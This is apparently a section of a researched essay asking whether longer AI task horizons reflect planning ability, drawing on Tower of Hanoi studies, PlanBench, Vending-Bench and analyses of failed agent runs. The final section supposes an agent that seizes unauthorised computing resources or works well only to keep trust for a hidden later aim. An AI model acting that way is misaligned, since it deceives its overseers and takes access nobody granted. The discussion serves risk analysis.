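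All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But when models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error. Accuracy on each new step also fell as the task went on, partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers rewrote a model's earlier answers to include more errors, it made more errors afterwards. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

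The researchers also measured how many steps a model could complete in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's success rate per step would be about 99.99% and Claude Sonnet 4's about 99.95%, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points would produce a fivefold difference in length.

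Sinha and colleagues give the general relation. If a model completes each step with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Ord's half-life model can also be applied to steps instead of human time. An AI model that gets 99% of steps right can then complete 69-step tasks about 50% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete 693-step tasks at the same rate.

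Time horizons could grow a great deal without any improvement in planning. If an hour of human work contains 60 steps, a one-hour horizon requires a success rate of about 98.8% per step, and a 27-hour horizon requires about 99.96%. An agent could make that improvement by making fewer mistakes in carrying out steps, while its plans stayed the same.

That calculation shows only what is possible. On METR's tasks, agents can write a program to do repetitive work such as adding up numbers, and they can often notice and fix mistakes. Sinha and colleagues did not give models the chance to do either. They say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world tasks. Still, their experiment is a good reason to doubt that doubling a model's time horizon means its planning ability has doubled.

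### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Sinha and colleagues were partly responding to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple interpreted similar failures as a limit on reasoning. The Apple researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, with 25 attempts at each size, and used a simulator to check every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks, which require 255 moves. Near the point of failure, the models also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit.

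Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers see this as further evidence of limited reasoning. But if the models had been failing because they couldn't find a plan, supplying one should have helped. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models already knew the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed to execute it all the way through.

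In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected to the experiment itself. Models sometimes stopped partway and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models almost always wrote a correct one. However, Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is so well known that the models may have memorized it.

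Lawsen also found that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds only three people, six or more pairs can't all cross.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that models failed long before they ran out of space, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. They also noted that models did badly on River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake there by the fourth move, although it could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

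Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Even when they asked for only a few moves at a time, so that answer length was no longer an issue, the model began to fail at about eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

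This is a clear case of a longer task requiring less planning. With room for four in the boat, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips without ever separating an actor from their agent. With five pairs and room for three, the solution is much shorter, but there is no such routine. A careless choice can leave the group stuck a few trips later, so each trip requires more thought about the next ones.

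Later work has made the execution account of the Tower of Hanoi more convincing. Meyerson and colleagues found that when models produced one move at a time, their error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a way that small errors could produce a sudden collapse. In their account, slight inaccuracies in how a model directs its attention add up over a long text, and the model makes a mistake once the total crosses a threshold. In a simple version of their formula, which allows errors in two independent directions, the chance of a fully correct answer is

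$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* measures how noisy the model is. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model solves the eight-disk puzzle half the time, this formula predicts 94% success with seven disks, 16% with nine and 4% with ten. That looks like a collapse of reasoning, although the model's noise level never changes. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts and mostly found a close fit, although it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one.

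Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, still report sudden collapses on nine kinds of puzzle, in tests that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles grow, while a sharp drop points to shallow rules of thumb. The calculation above shows why a sharp drop can't establish which of the two a model is using. They also found that models that improved on one family of puzzles did not necessarily improve on others. This finding is more relevant to the inference from task length, because it counts against the premise that an ability to plan carries over to new settings.

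### Benchmarks that test the plan itself

PlanBench tests planning without execution. A model receives a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and must write a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. Typical problems involve rearranging stacks of blocks or delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. Some versions disguise the problem by replacing meaningful words.

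Good models now solve nearly all of PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% across four of its datasets, two of them disguised. The smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 77% alone and 92% in a scaffold built for planning. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than in the scaffold, where it solved every problem in three of the datasets and more than 90% in the fourth. As with MAKER, scores achieved in the scaffold measure the whole system and are weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

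PlanBench has become a fairly easy test. Its block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and take at most 16 steps, according to Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 much harder problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than a thousand steps. They compared the models, which had no tools, with specialised planning programs, including winners of an international competition. To test for recall, they also replaced every meaningful name with random characters.

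| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Random names don't entirely rule out memory. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, such as a grid on which the player pushes boxes. But random names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it never did. If Gemini relied mainly on recalling familiar domains, it should have lost far more in those it didn't recognise.

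This is the best evidence here that language models can plan. It also gives some support to inferring planning ability from task length, because planning scores rose over the same years as time horizons. But both could have risen because companies trained models to reason at length, so the shared trend doesn't show that long tasks measure planning.

Even in these tests, a long plan doesn't always require looking far ahead. In the block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, a method that works for almost any number of blocks. The models did especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of actions. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where a badly placed box can make the problem unsolvable, Gemini solved only 15 of 45 problems, while the best planning program solved 22.

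The tests also give models a complete and accurate list of actions and their effects, which agents in real surroundings usually have to work out. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, is somewhat closer to real conditions because it makes models navigate a large collection of software tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77% of its tasks, in about 20 turns on average, while most other models scored below 60%.

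### Running a simulated business

Unlike a puzzle, which ends when the player reaches the goal, a business continues to be affected by its earlier decisions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language-model agents operate a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each sub-task is very simple, so the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent can keep acting sensibly toward one objective. The agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Backlund and Petersson also note that the work involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities that could also serve harmful purposes.

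The company Andon Labs has since made the test more demanding. Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each with its own machine, as *AutoVend* (2026) describes. Competition should make planning more important, because each agent has to allow for what the others may do.

Profit is the natural measure of success in such a business, but an agent can earn a good profit without much planning. If a machine sells ten cans a day and deliveries take five days, an agent that reorders whenever 50 cans are left will never run out while demand stays steady. It would need to plan only if something changed, such as the weather, the supplier or a competitor's prices. Profit is therefore better evidence of planning when an agent earns more than the best fixed rule would. Poor results don't necessarily show poor planning either, since an agent may make a sensible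 plan and then lose track of it. *AutoVend* makes the more general point that a benchmark's final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

### How agents fail long tasks

Several groups have tried to find out whether completing long tasks shows planning by reading the records of failed runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify 6,967 mistakes from software engineering and computer-use tasks. By that count, poor execution is a larger problem than poor planning, with faulty actions making up 45.1% of the mistakes and faulty planning 24.0%.

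But one bad plan can cause many bad actions. If an agent decides to repair the wrong file and then makes three failed edits to it, only one of the four mistakes is a planning error, but it caused the other three. The same study found that the first error was one of reasoning or planning in 46% of the runs that went wrong. Agents rarely caught and corrected that first error, so it often persisted to the end of the run.

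*OdysseyArena* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It reviews 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview in environments where the agent has to discover the rules, and finds an inability to plan in only two. A run could have more than one problem. In 38 runs, the agent settled on a mediocre strategy too soon without properly testing alternatives. In 27, it found useful information but later failed to retrieve it or give it enough weight, and in 13 it kept repeating an invalid action after being told it didn't work.

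The number of planning failures is small only if planning is defined narrowly. An agent that settles on a strategy too soon has failed to decide which experiments would be worth running, and Carlsmith counts that decision as part of planning. Depending on the definition, planning failed in as few as two of the 47 runs or as many as 40. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses yet another definition, which counts even a mistyped command as a kind of planning error. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

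Agents also seem to fail more often because they don't use information than because they lack it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure. In 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on it. A planner is supposed to revise its model of the world when evidence contradicts it, so failing to do so is a kind of planning failure, even if the original plan was reasonable.

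It is harder to tell how often agents give up early. The models that shortened their Tower of Hanoi solutions may have judged the full list pointless, or they may have been unable to produce it. In some runs, the agent appears to have given up when something else ended the run. In one hand-made set of failed runs, 45% ended because the model provider's content filter crashed the run, and the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

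*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested the role of planning more directly. In simple, fully predictable environments, agents that chose each step by how good it looked at the time went wrong early and rarely recovered. When the researchers made agents look ahead and compare whole courses of action, they stayed on a correct path much longer and often recovered from mistakes. This large improvement suggests that the agents had been doing little planning before, since agents that already chose actions by working out their later effects should have gained little.

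That result fits the premise that considering the effects of their actions helps agents complete long chains of decisions. It also shows that agents can attempt such tasks without considering those effects, and they may still succeed when the tasks are easier or more forgiving. To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to study successful long runs as well as failed ones, and check whether the agents had anticipated the difficulties they overcame or just kept trying until something worked.

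### What task length leaves out

Even if every long task required planning, a time horizon would not show whether an agent has objectives beyond its assigned task. Two agents that do the same work equally well would have the same horizon, even if one wants only to complete the task and the other completes it to keep people's trust for some later aim.

An agent without a lasting objective could still seek power during its task, for example by taking computing resources it had no permission to use. But its reason to do so would normally end with the task, while an agent with a lasting objective could have a reason to keep what it gained. Longer tasks give both kinds of agent more time to seek power, but completing a long task doesn't show whether an agent has a lasting objective.

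Task length is also weak evidence of strategic awareness. Language models learn from long discussions of money, influence and computer security, so they can probably answer many questions about gaining and losing power. But a strategically aware agent also uses that knowledge when it plans, and an agent can debug a program for days without needing to use it.

Some long tasks require a little strategic awareness. An agent whose access to a server expires overnight has to realise that it will lose the ability to act, and save its work or ask for an extension beforehand. Such situations are probably more common in longer tasks, so the ability to complete longer tasks may be weak evidence of strategic awareness. A better test would be to change only the deadline or the access rights and see whether the agent changes its plan before problems arise.
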